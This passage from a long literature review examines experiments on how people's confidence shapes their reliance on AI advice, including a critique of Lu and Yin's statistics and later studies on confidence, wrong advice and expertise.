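- Among workers whose agreements had mostly been unsure, there was no significant difference between those with confident disagreements and those with unsure ones.

The pattern was the same on later profiles where the model was right and on those where it was wrong.

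This is hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of Experiment 1, which is that people judge a model by how often it agrees with them when they feel sure. On that reading, the workers with unsure agreements and confident disagreements should have relied on the model least, because it had matched the majority on only two of their six high-confidence profiles. There was no sign that they did, and the trend was toward slightly less reliance among workers who had been sure about everything.

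Lu and Yin conclude that people take an "integrated view" of their agreements and disagreements with a model, and they suggest how this might work. When a worker is confident, a disagreement looks like an obvious mistake by the model, while an agreement is evidence that a model without obvious mistakes is also capable. When the worker is unsure, an agreement is little evidence that the model is right, but it may reassure the worker that the model reasons as they do. Lu and Yin did not test this explanation and call for further studies of how these impressions combine.

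### A lower opinion and the same behaviour

Workers who had experienced confident disagreement were less inclined to agree that the model gave a reliable recommendation "in each task" (p < .001), whether their agreements had been confident or unsure. Among workers with unsure agreements, confident disagreement therefore lowered opinions of the model's reliability but had no detectable effect on behaviour.

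Workers' ratings of the model's competence and of their overall trust in it showed roughly the same interaction as reliance did. Their ratings of its reliability did not, and neither did their ratings of what Lu and Yin call faith, the belief that the model would provide the best solution when workers were not sure of their own prediction. Faith was higher among workers who had been unsure when they agreed with the model than among those who had been confident (p = .042).

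That rating may explain much of the gap between opinion and behaviour. All ten later profiles were low-confidence tasks, the situation that the faith question describes. A worker could believe the model makes mistakes on easy cases and still think it the best available guide to hard ones. As the section on theory showed, someone who lowers their estimate of a model's accuracy may still do best to follow it when unsure. The experiment cannot show whether these workers would have overruled the model on later cases they felt sure about, because there were none.

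The workers' estimates of accuracy point to another explanation. On average, those with unsure agreements rated the model's accuracy lower than the other workers did, but they also rated their own accuracy lower. When the researchers subtracted each worker's estimate of their own accuracy from their estimate of the model's, the differences followed the same pattern as reliance. This fits the rule from research on industrial automation, under which people may trust a model less after a confident disagreement and still rely on it if they trust themselves even less.

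Under either explanation, these workers seem to have noticed the warning and may have had good reason not to act on it, so "not alarmed enough" describes them poorly.

### How solid the statistics are

The analysis of Experiment 3 leaves out almost a quarter of the workers. Lu and Yin designed the experiment so that everyone would agree with the model on about eight of the first 12 profiles, but the group averages ranged from 6.61 to 8.27, and Experiment 1 had shown that the amount of agreement affects reliance. They therefore searched for the widest range of agreement within which the four groups did not differ significantly, and kept only the 308 of 402 workers who had agreed with the model on eight profiles or fewer.

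Although this exclusion solves one problem, it can also undo the comparability that random assignment created, because how often workers agreed with the model depended partly on which profiles they were given. The cut-off probably removed the most people from the group with confident agreements and unsure disagreements, where the average was already above eight. Those who remained had agreed with the model less than was typical for their group, perhaps because they were careless or unusually independent, and such people might also respond differently to advice. The significant drop in reliance came from comparing this group with one other. The direction of any bias is unknown.

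Some of the published figures are also difficult to reconcile. For the third experiment, Lu and Yin report drops of 0.28 standard deviations in the agreement fraction and 0.27 in the switch fraction. If the 308 workers were spread fairly evenly over the four groups, drops of that size would have p-values between .08 and .10, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. The drops would have to be between 0.5 and 0.6 standard deviations to produce the reported corrected p-values of .005 and .002. The effect sizes and p-values do match in the first two experiments, so one set of figures for the third may be wrong, or the effect sizes may be on another scale. If the p-values are right, the drop was about twice as large as stated, but if the effect sizes are right, it was not statistically significant.

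If the p-values are right, the significant interaction is evidence that confident disagreement matters less to people whose agreements have been unsure. The researchers write in their introduction that it "brings about no impact on reliance" in this case, but a non-significant difference doesn't establish that. The published statistics, again assuming groups of equal size, imply an estimated effect close to zero for these workers, with a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. The data are therefore compatible with a drop in reliance nearly as large as the effect of agreement on the agreement fraction in Experiment 1.

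The researchers also had not predicted this interaction. An unexpected pattern in one sample is a good reason to run another experiment, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

### From this result to users who lack expertise

Lu and Yin's inference about expertise follows from this result only if people who feel they lack expertise are unsure about most cases, and so are usually unsure when they agree with a model.

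The experiment did not measure expertise, real or perceived. Workers were assigned at random to the groups with unsure agreements, and before the experiment they were on average no less skilled or confident than the others. The difference was that they received harder profiles. These workers did give lower estimates of their own accuracy, which gives the inference some support, because a run of hard profiles may have made them feel less competent. But feeling unsure about a dozen strangers' dates is much milder than a patient's settled belief that they know nothing about medicine. Such a patient might defer more readily than the workers did, or might treat the few things they are sure of as especially reliable.

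The sequence of cases was also unusual. The workers whose behaviour supports the inference saw a model contradict the majority on four of their six high-confidence profiles and on none of their low-confidence ones. No group in the experiment saw disagreements on both kinds of profile, as a novice using a real model normally would.

Ignoring a confident disagreement was also not clearly a mistake in this experiment, because the disagreements gave workers no good reason to think that the model was worse than they were. The model was right in two of the four disagreements, so always siding with it would have worked as well on them as always siding with the majority. Across the whole first batch, the model and the majority answer were each right on 10 of the 12 profiles.

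On the later profiles, a worker who followed the model would probably have made better predictions, on average, than one who didn't. The model had been right on seven of those ten profiles in Experiment 1. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022), about 100 people judged 50 profiles from the same speed-dating data, and the majority answer was right 64% of the time. A typical individual usually does worse than a majority vote, and people found the later profiles hard. If following the model was the better policy, the workers who cut their reliance after confident disagreements may have relied on it too little, and those who seemed insufficiently alarmed may have behaved sensibly.

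The inference could still be true. Where the model is usually wrong when it contradicts a confident user, failing to react would lead to worse decisions, and Experiment 3 gives some reason to suspect that people who are mostly unsure would fail to react. A direct test would measure people's sense of their own expertise, make the model wrong in most of the confident disagreements, and include later cases that people are sure about. Lu and Yin advise caution about applying their results to other tasks, to experts, or to decisions with much higher stakes than a one-dollar bonus. They suggest that designers explain the model's decision whenever a confident disagreement occurs, and do not propose louder warnings.

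### Later experiments

No published replication of Experiment 3 appears to exist, and none of the later studies closest to it tests the interaction.

The study most similar in design is *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* by Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), who describe the 2021 paper as the closest to their own. They had 493 online workers predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years of release. The first batch contained five easy cases and ten hard ones, on which people in an earlier study had been divided. After a worker answered each hard case, the software showed a prediction from one of two real models, chosen so that the worker saw agreement on exactly nine, five or one of the ten. Because this selection depended on each worker's answers, the researchers didn't need to discard workers afterwards for agreeing too often.

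Agreement on these hard cases made little difference to later reliance. It had virtually no effect on the agreement fraction. Among workers who received no feedback, the switch fraction was 0.09 higher after five agreements than after one, a difference that fell just short of significance (p < .07, one-tailed). When Fogliato and colleagues looked only at the hard cases in the second batch, the increase from one agreement to five was significant on all their measures of reliance, but nine agreements produced no further increase.

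More agreement did make workers more confident when they had no feedback. Those who saw the model agree with them five times rated their own predictive ability 0.38 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who saw it agree once. They had little reason for this confidence, since workers were right on only 45% of the hard cases. A model that happens to agree with people on cases they find difficult can therefore make them more confident without making them more accurate.

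The study provides little evidence about confident disagreement, because Fogliato and colleagues deliberately kept it rare. On the easy cases, 64% of workers agreed with the algorithm every time. The results suggest that people learn only a little about a model from agreement on cases they are unsure of, which is compatible with Lu and Yin's account. They don't show whether a few confident disagreements would have changed these workers' behaviour.

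In the study that used the same speed-dating data, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues compared decision aids that were equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. Some aids erred on cases that most people get wrong, while others erred on cases that most people get right, so their mistakes would have looked absurd to most participants. Across three tasks and 901 participants, people were more likely to accept contradictory advice from the aids with human-like errors and thought those aids were more accurate, even though they had received feedback on every case in the first batch. This suggests that the overall accuracy figure in Experiment 2 may have removed the effect of agreement because it didn't show which mistakes the model had made. People who can see individual mistakes may continue to distrust a model because of the absurd ones, whatever its overall accuracy.

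Disagreement from other people can also reduce reliance on an AI model, whether or not the model is right. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), participants saw the opinions of human peers alongside an AI model's recommendation. These second opinions reduced over-reliance when the model was wrong, but they also led participants to under-rely on it when it was right and the peers disagreed. Making people more responsive to disagreement is therefore not enough to improve their decisions.

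*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) provides the later evidence least favourable to the inference about expertise. The researchers showed 300 people pictures of either shapes or animals. Some were familiar, such as circles and cats, and others were invented shapes or obscure animals such as the kakapo. A simulated AI named each one, and participants said whether they thought it was right. They received no feedback, but they could tell without it when the AI misnamed something familiar, such as a circle. The AI was accurate in the first phase, made more mistakes in the second, and became accurate again in the third.

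As the AI's answers on familiar items got worse, participants became less willing to accept its answers about the invented shapes, in which they had no expertise. Two features of the experiment may explain why the result differed from the 2021 one. The AI's mistakes on familiar items were obvious, whereas even a confident guess about a stranger's date can easily be wrong. The AI had also mostly agreed with participants in the first phase about things they were certain of, so their experience resembled that of the workers in Experiment 3 who were confident when they agreed with the AI, and whose reliance also fell.

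## Experiments that record users' confidence before and after the AI disagrees

Lu and Yin inferred their workers' confidence from how sure other people had felt about the same profiles. Other researchers ask each participant to rate their own confidence before the advice, and sometimes again afterwards. We can use those ratings to check whether people who feel sure of an answer keep it when an AI model contradicts them, and whether the contradiction makes them less sure.

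People can keep an answer and still lose confidence in it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 304 people, therefore measures changes of stance ("belief switch") separately from changes in how strongly someone holds a stance ("belief shift").

### Confident users hold out more often

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave visual puzzles to 27 master's students in scientific and technical subjects. Each puzzle was a grid of patterns with one panel missing and eight candidates to fill it. Students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's choice, and could then change their answer. The screen showed the AI's past accuracy as about 76%, and every correct answer earned 10 shekels. Students worked through two blocks of up to eight puzzles,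 and a block ended early once the AI had contradicted them four times. This produced 206 of a possible 216 disagreements for analysis.

Students who had rated their confidence at 1 adopted the AI's answer in 81.8% of disagreements, compared with 35.9% for those who had rated it at 5. In the statistical model, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). Starting from 81.8%, or odds of about 4.5 to 1, a one-point increase in confidence lowers the odds to 2.6 to 1, or 72%. A four-point increase lowers them to about 0.5 to 1, or 34%, close to the observed 35.9%.

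The model adjusts for whether the student's first answer was right and whether the AI's was, so differences in accuracy don't explain why confident students kept their answers more often. But the analysis was exploratory, and confidence was not randomly assigned, so the link may exist because some students are both more confident and more stubborn than others.

The protection was also partial. Students gave up more than a third of the answers they felt surest of when the AI disagreed, even though its advertised error rate was about one in four.

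### Whether holding out was right

The percentages that Cohen and colleagues report imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 disagreements and wrong in 98. Students would therefore have been right in 108 if they had always switched to the AI's answer, and in at most 98 if they had never switched, because they were wrong whenever they disagreed with a correct answer. The number for never switching is probably well below 98, since students were right on only 37% of all the puzzles before seeing the AI's answer, and both sides must have been wrong in some disagreements.

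After seeing the AI's answer, the students switched in some of the 206 disagreements and kept their own answer in others, and they were right in 103. They would have done about as well by always accepting the AI's answer. They adopted the AI's answer in 65% of the disagreements where it was right, and ended up with the correct answer in 34% of those where it was wrong.

Students may still have been wise to keep their answers when they were most confident. Keeping an answer is the better choice if the student's most confident answers are right more often than the AI's answers to the same puzzles. This rule from the theory section still applies with eight options, because when both answers are wrong, it makes no difference which one the student gives. Cohen and colleagues do not report accuracy at each level of confidence, so we can't check whether the students met this condition. The average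 confidence rating of 3.66 out of 5 seems high for people who were right 37% of the time, though such a rating is not a probability.

There is independent evidence that people too often reject advice from good advisers. The University of Milan-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes research in which people fell furthest short of the best possible use of advice when the adviser was very good, which is when advice could have helped them most. Telling people how able they and the adviser were did not remove the problem. They seemed to accept that the adviser knew more on average but made an exception for the case in front of them. A confident novice who overrules a strong model may be making the same exception.

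Keeping one's own answer is easier to defend when people are about as accurate as the model. In *Why not both?* (2025), researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute had 112 online workers predict whether a person earned more than $100,000 a year from a profile of eight facts, such as age, education and occupation. Workers were about as accurate as the model, which was right on 75% of the selected profiles. The researchers chose the profiles so that each worker saw four for every combination of high and low worker and model confidence. Workers answered before and after seeing the model's prediction. How much information they saw about the model's confidence and reasoning depended on their group.

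The model improved workers' accuracy mainly when its confidence was high and theirs was low. The improvement was significant in three of the four groups. When workers' confidence was high and the model's was low, its advice made virtually no difference to their accuracy. When both were high, accuracy fell slightly, but the fall was significant only in the group that also saw explanations. On this task, confidence seems to have led people to use the model roughly where they needed it.

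Switching to the model's answer was usually a good decision too. Workers who switched were right 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the group. There were only two possible answers, so their original answers would have been right 30% to 42% of the time.

The workers also rated how much they had relied on the model and how much they trusted its prediction. When workers were confident, their reliance ratings were 13.35% lower, about three times the effect of the model's own confidence, but their trust ratings were 7.24% higher. Confident workers probably agreed with the model on most profiles, and so had reason to trust it without relying on it.

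These workers began with 12 practice profiles and learned the person's real income after each one, so they could see the model make mistakes and find out how accurate they were themselves. Most participants in this literature don't get such feedback, and people who have never had it may be worse at judging when to be confident.

### Wrong advice and the loss of "I don't know"

The experiments so far treat confidence as something the user already has before the disagreement, but advice can also change it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI model.

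The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions and a model (Step 3.5 Flash) that almost always got them wrong. When advice is good, following it is sensible, so a drop in independent judgement is hard to interpret. The advice here was too poor to justify following it, although participants did not know how poor it was.

In the first of five experiments, people consulted the model live, and about 10% of their requests failed. The second experiment replaced the live model with recordings of its wrong answers, which the later experiments also used. From the third experiment on, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

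| Experiment | Participants | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
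| 4 (automatic advice) | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment, whether or not people asked for its advice. Across the groups without payment, 27.5% of answers were correct when people worked alone and 9.2% when they had the AI. So on at least 18 of every 100 questions, people who would have answered correctly alone did not do so with the AI.

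Only Experiment 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with the AI. "I don't know" responses, which presumably got low ratings and were much more common among people working alone, could explain only a small part of this gap. Even if all of those responses were rated zero, excluding them would raise the average for people working alone only to about 36.

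When people worked alone, their average confidence was 29.6 out of 100, close to their accuracy of 28%, though this match does not show that they were more accurate on the answers they were surer of. With the AI, their average confidence was 75.9 and their accuracy was 10%. The advice therefore made users' own confidence less reliable, and without feedback that is the only cue they have for judging the model.

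Payment slightly reduced requests for advice, from 5.44 to 4.93 out of a possible six in Experiment 2 and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Experiment 3. People with the AI also gave more correct answers when money was at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected payment to make people decline more often and the AI to weaken this effect, but they found no sign of weakening in any of the three experiments. Among people with the AI, payment had no detectable effect on confidence, which was 73.5 with payment and 75.9 without. Under the payment rule, the average paid participant in Experiment 2 would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 8 cents without it, while a participant who declined every question would have lost nothing.

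For most of these answers, people probably had no opinion of their own for the AI to contradict. The researchers did not record a first answer before the advice, but an average confidence of 29.6 suggests that people working alone were mostly guessing. Marcoccia and colleagues find the deference in their experiments striking because people usually move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. But people who discount advice in that way already have an opinion, and someone who has no idea what colour the turtle is has none to move from.

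Some of the lost correct answers may still have come from people who felt sure, but the data can't show how many. The AI's failure rate also resulted from the study's design. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were frequently right on the others. It remains untested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same extent when the advice is usually correct, though losing them would do less harm in that case.

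The experiment with automatic advice matters most for confident disagreement. A contradiction can only alarm people who have already reached an answer. If users see the AI's answer before they have thought about the question, they may adopt it, feel 75% sure of it, and never discover that they would have answered differently. The two-stage procedure in most studies prevents this by having participants answer first, so it probably overstates how often ordinary users experience a confident disagreement.

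### Confidence after help with a plan

Advice can also raise confidence when a task has no clear right answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had 200 people plan four events, including a staff retreat and a camping trip. A button next to the text box produced a ready-made plan from GPT-4. Before and after each plan, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7.

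Participants asked for the AI's plan 81% of the time. They asked less often when they were confident in their own planning and more often when they were confident in the AI, which fits the rule from research on industrial automation. Among those who asked, people who were more confident in their own planning also copied the AI's plan less. Afterwards, people who had asked became more confident in the AI, and people who had declined became more confident in themselves.

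These people chose whether to ask the AI, and those who declined may have differed from the start, so that last result may not mean that using the AI holds back self-confidence. In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. Because assignment was random, this study is better evidence of what advice does.

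The researchers had secretly removed one important step from each of the AI's plans. In the first study, people who declined the advice included the missing step in 30% of their plans, compared with 15% for people who took it. But the plans of people who took the advice were longer and covered about twice as many of the steps in a model answer (55% compared with 27%). Their extra confidence therefore had some basis in the quality of their work, even though they would have been more likely to include the missing step on their own. The AI left the step out without saying it was unnecessary, so they had no disagreement to notice.

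An experiment with clear right answers produced a similar increase. *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* compared the confidence of 458 people who classified images with no advice, with AI advice, or with AI advice and a statement of how certain the AI was. It concludes that advice can increase overconfidence, and that showing the AI's certainty reduces this effect.

### When the AI contradicts an answer already given

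Direct contradiction can have the opposite effect. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment that Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School ran with 440 people. After a short conversation with another player, participants decided how much money to give that person. They then predicted how much the other player had given them, rated their confidence, and saw what they believed was an AI's estimate. The researchers had set this estimate above or below each participant's own prediction, so it always disagreed with them. Participants then made a final prediction and rated their confidence again.

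People were less confident after the AI's advice, and confidence fell further among those who rejected the advice. Some of them kept their answer but became less sure of it.

It is reasonable to lose confidence when the AI disagrees. As Christensen argues about the restaurant bill, a disagreement is evidence against both parties, so even a user who is justified in keeping an answer should usually be less confident in it than before. It also makes sense that people who accepted the advice lost less confidence, since their final prediction had moved towards the AI's estimate, whereas those who rejected the advice were rating an answer that the AI had just disputed.

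Part of the difference may arise because people who reject advice tend to start out more confident, and a high first rating has more room to fall when a researcher asks again. The experiment had no group that rated their confidence twice without seeing any advice, so we can't tell how much confidence would have fallen anyway.

Soleimanof and Neufeld also looked at how well participants' confidence matched their accuracy. Among people for whom the two matched, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Initial confidence therefore seems to affect advice-taking most when it matches accuracy, though the two groups may have differed in other ways that explain the result.

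In another 2026 study, from Michigan, 482 people considered personal dilemmas, and the AI's disagreement did not lower their confidence. An obvious explanation for the different result is that the money task has a correct answer and a dilemma does not. If I predict that the other player gave me $3 and an AI says $7, at least one of us is wrong. If I think I should skip my cousin's wedding and an AI says I should go, I can put the difference down to values and remain as sure as I was.

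However, whether the questions had correct answers cannot fully explain the results. Both the film questions and the visual puzzles had them. On the film questions, the AI's wrong advice was associated with much higher confidence, but on the puzzles, average confidence hardly changed when students saw the AI's choice, going from 3.66 to 3.61. That average includes puzzles on which the AI agreed with the student, so confidence may have fallen after disagreements and risen after agreements.

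AI responses can also affect people's opinions about personal matters. The radio station WUOT (2026) reported on an experiment in which Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. People who talked to an affirming AI became 25% more convinced that they were right than people who talked to a non-affirming one. This is compatible with the Michigan result if affirmation raises confidence and disagreement leaves it unchanged. That would be worrying for anyone who relies on disagreement as a safeguard.

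The two experiments also differ in what the user knows. A participant in the money game has had one short conversation with the other player, and could easily believe that an AI is better at interpreting such conversations. Someone with a family dilemma knows the family, so they have good reason to think that the AI is worse informed. On Christensen's account, this would justify giving its opinion less weight, whether or not a correct answer exists.

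The form of the advice may matter too, because users can answer advice about a dilemma with reasons but have nothing to argue with when they see an estimate on a screen. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds in conversation, presenting itself either as an AI or as a person. People argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, apparently because they thought an AI could not be persuaded, and they ended up more persuaded. Arguing makes people produce reasons for their original view, which strengthens it. When participants received a message they could not answer, the AI was no more persuasive than the supposed human.

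Tomaino's comparison shows that the chance to reply can change the effect of the same source, but because it compares an AI with a person, it does not show whether a conversation with an AI lowers confidence more or less than a bare estimate does. The existence of a correct answer is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the difference between the money game and the dilemmas. Separating it from private knowledge would take questions such as whether a participant's own friend will accept an invitation, which has a definite answer that the participant is better placed to predict than any AI. If confidence falls after a disagreement about the friend as much as it does in the money game, the existence of a correct answer probably explains the difference. If confidence holds steady, private knowledge is the better explanation.

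### How people can resist now and rely just as much later

The confident students' resistance is consistent with the 2021 result, which concerned reliance in later cases. A user who learned nothing from disagreements could produce both results by always following the model when unsure and overruling it when sure. Like the students, this user would keep their own answer when confident, and would then follow the model on later hard cases just as they would have without the earlier disagreements.

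The income study suggests that the habit may be a good one. It fails when the model is bad at hard cases too, and a user with this habit would keep following the model on hard cases no matter how many mistakes it had made on easy ones.

The result from the money game has another possible explanation. If a contradiction lowers both people's trust in the model and their confidence in themselves, the difference between the two may not change. Under the rule from research on industrial automation, their reliance would then not change either.

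### An experiment that could measure both

No experiment described so far follows the same people as they answer confidently, see the AI contradict them, and then face later cases of both kinds. Such an experiment could combine parts of the existing designs. Participants would first say how good they think they are at the task. They would then answer yes/no questions under the usual judge-advisor procedure, stating the chance that they are right, from 50% to 100%, before and after the advice. The questions would come in two batches, and in the second, everyone would see the same questions and the same AI answers.

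In the first batch, the software would wait until a participant gave an answer with, say, 90% confidence, and only then decide at random whether the AI agreed or disagreed. Both groups would contain people who had been equally sure. The software would separately randomize whether the AI agreed when participants were unsure. Because the correct answers are stored in the software, it could also make the AI wrong in most of the confident disagreements for some participants and right in most of them for others. Relying less on the AI afterwards would be sensible for those whose AI was mostly wrong and a mistake for the others. The question set would need some items that mislead most people, so that participants make enough confident errors.

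The second batch should include both questions that people feel sure about and questions they feel unsure about. The fraction of answers that users switch, measured separately for each kind of question, would distinguish a user who has learned to distrust the model from one with the fixed habit. The user Lu and Yin worry about would see the AI wrongly contradict several confident answers and later give up correct answers they were sure of.

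Asking participants to rate the AI's accuracy and their own before and after the first batch would show whether their trust and self-confidence had changed together. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, a study of deepfake detection, tracked trust as it developed, using computational modelling to show that participants' trust in the AI changed with their expectations of its ability and influenced their willingness to agree with it. Participants performed no differently whether they received the advice alongside the decision or after making a first judgement.

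Two extra groups would be worth adding. One would answer each question twice without any advice, to show how much confidence changes when people merely reconsider. The other would never rate their confidence, because being asked for ratings may change behaviour. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked for confidence ratings, only 17% of responses from unpaid people working alone were "I don't know", compared with 32% to 44% in the experiments without ratings. They suspect that the ratings encouraged guessing.

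The experiment would need about 770 people in each group to estimate the effect of confident disagreement with a margin of error of 0.1 standard deviations. Lu and Yin had about 77 people in each group, so their estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

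## Comparisons of laypeople and experts

Lu and Yin's inference is about people who feel they lack expertise, but most experiments on AI advice recruit only novices, so they can't show whether expertise matters. The few studies that compare people of different skill levels generally find that the less skilled follow wrong advice more. The reason is harder to establish, because a novice who follows wrong advice may initially have been unsure, confidently wrong, or confidently right. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a measure of expertise, a confidence rating from before the advice, and separate results for cases where participants confidently disagreed with the AI.

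### Laypeople judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 people without medical training and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

The laypeople first learned the common warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They then judged 12 photographs, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles, with and without help from an AI that was right about ten of them. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, three similar photographs, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. The researchers gave GPT-4V another model's answer and asked it to explain why that answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

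Laypeople's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11.1 percentage points, which implies a gain of only about one point on melanomas. The AI therefore mostly prevented false alarms and did little to help people spot cancer.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
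| Stated confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The gains and losses grew together, and in every row the loss is 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain. The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more without making them better at telling good advice from bad, which would have increased the gains and reduced the losses. When the AI was wrong, written explanations caused a significantly larger loss than stated confidence alone (p = .035), although the overall changes in the last column did not differ significantly.

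In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that a wrong model hurts people's performance more than a right one helps it. Laypeople were right about 70% of the time on their own, so correct advice could improve only about 30 answers in every 100, while wrong advice could spoil about 70. The greater harm therefore doesn't show that people found wrong advice more convincing. If people were equally accurate on the photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong, written explanations produced 45% of the possible gain (13.4 out of 30) and 30% of the possible loss (21.1 out of 70). The 30% figure would be higher if the AI's mistakes were on photographs that people also found difficult.

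This AI was right on 83.3% of the photographs and laypeople on 75.8%, so laypeople would also have done better on average by always deferring to it.

One of the AI's mistakes shows how an explanation can mislead a beginner. The AI classified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, with the written explanation that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Participants had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign, so a layperson who had decided that the mole was harmless would have seen the AI use that sign to contradict them.

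It is unknown whether such people had been confident. Xu and colleagues had about half of the participants answer and rate their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, but they do not report confident disagreements separately. Their data are probably enough to find out. Roughly 310 laypeople answered first, and each received wrong advice twice. If 70% of their first answers on those photographs were right, the AI wrongly contradicted a layperson more than 400 times, and each time the layperson had already rated their confidence.

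### Doctors and medical students

The doctors had a harder task, which was to look at a photograph and type up to three possible diagnoses without a list of options. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. When it was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, whichever kind of explanation they saw.

In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department at Columbia (DBMI), Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced users can come to treat it as part of the evidence. In a similar interpretation of their film experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer stops people deliberating before they have weighed it against their own view. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) adds that people find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one. These accounts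 are plausible, but the skin-disease study did not test them directly.

The doctors' resistance to wrong advice is also less impressive than it looks. Without the AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change. If doctors had given up 30% of their correct answers, the share estimated above for laypeople who read written explanations, their accuracy would have fallen by only about 3.5 percentage points. A drop that small could easily go undetected in a study of this size. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another would not have affected accuracy.

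Doctors who resisted the AI's advice also missed correct diagnoses. With the AI's help, doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, compared with 79% for the AI. The correct diagnosis was among their three choices in about 60% of cases, so many of them probably listed the AI's suggestion without ranking it first. That may be reasonable for a doctor who plans further tests, but by the usual measure it is under-reliance.

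Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. This comparison is fairer than the one with laypeople because the students and doctors did the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, meaning those whose correct answers all came from cases where the AI was right. The share was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (p = .037), and it was also higher among people with less expertise in skin disease (p = .005). The label does not separate deference from lack of skill, because someone who ignored the AI completely would still count as deferential if they were also wrong on the few cases the AI got wrong.

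The same problem affects another of the study's findings. Without the AI, the deferential laypeople had been right on 65.8% of the photographs, compared with 72.5% for the other laypeople. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. This may be true, but less skilled people are more likely to be classed as deferential even if the AI has no influence on them.

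Experience also seems to protect doctors less if they see the AI's answer before forming their own view. Among doctors who received written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Among laypeople, seeing the AI's answer first raised the share by an average of 8.4 points, but this increase was not significant after adjustment for other differences.

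Earlier research on clinicians is mixed. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which medical knowledge helped people resist wrong advice, others in which it made little difference, and others in which AI misled medical experts as well.

### Birdwatchers given faulty explanations

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (XAI is short for "explainable AI"), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) measured expertise by asking 136 people to identify six birds. They recruited participants mainly through birdwatching and conservation groups and from nature-related jobs. A clustering algorithm then divided the participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84% on the test, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

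Everyone then named 12 more birds, before and after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was right on six. Each answer came with an explanation, either a sentence describing the bird's plumage or three pictures of supposedly similar birds. Explanations could be faulty even when the answer was right. A sentence might mention a grey head that the species does not have, or the pictures might show other species.

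When the AI was wrong, experts kept their correct answers significantly more often than non-experts did, with both kinds of explanation. When the AI was right, non-experts were more willing to accept its advice.

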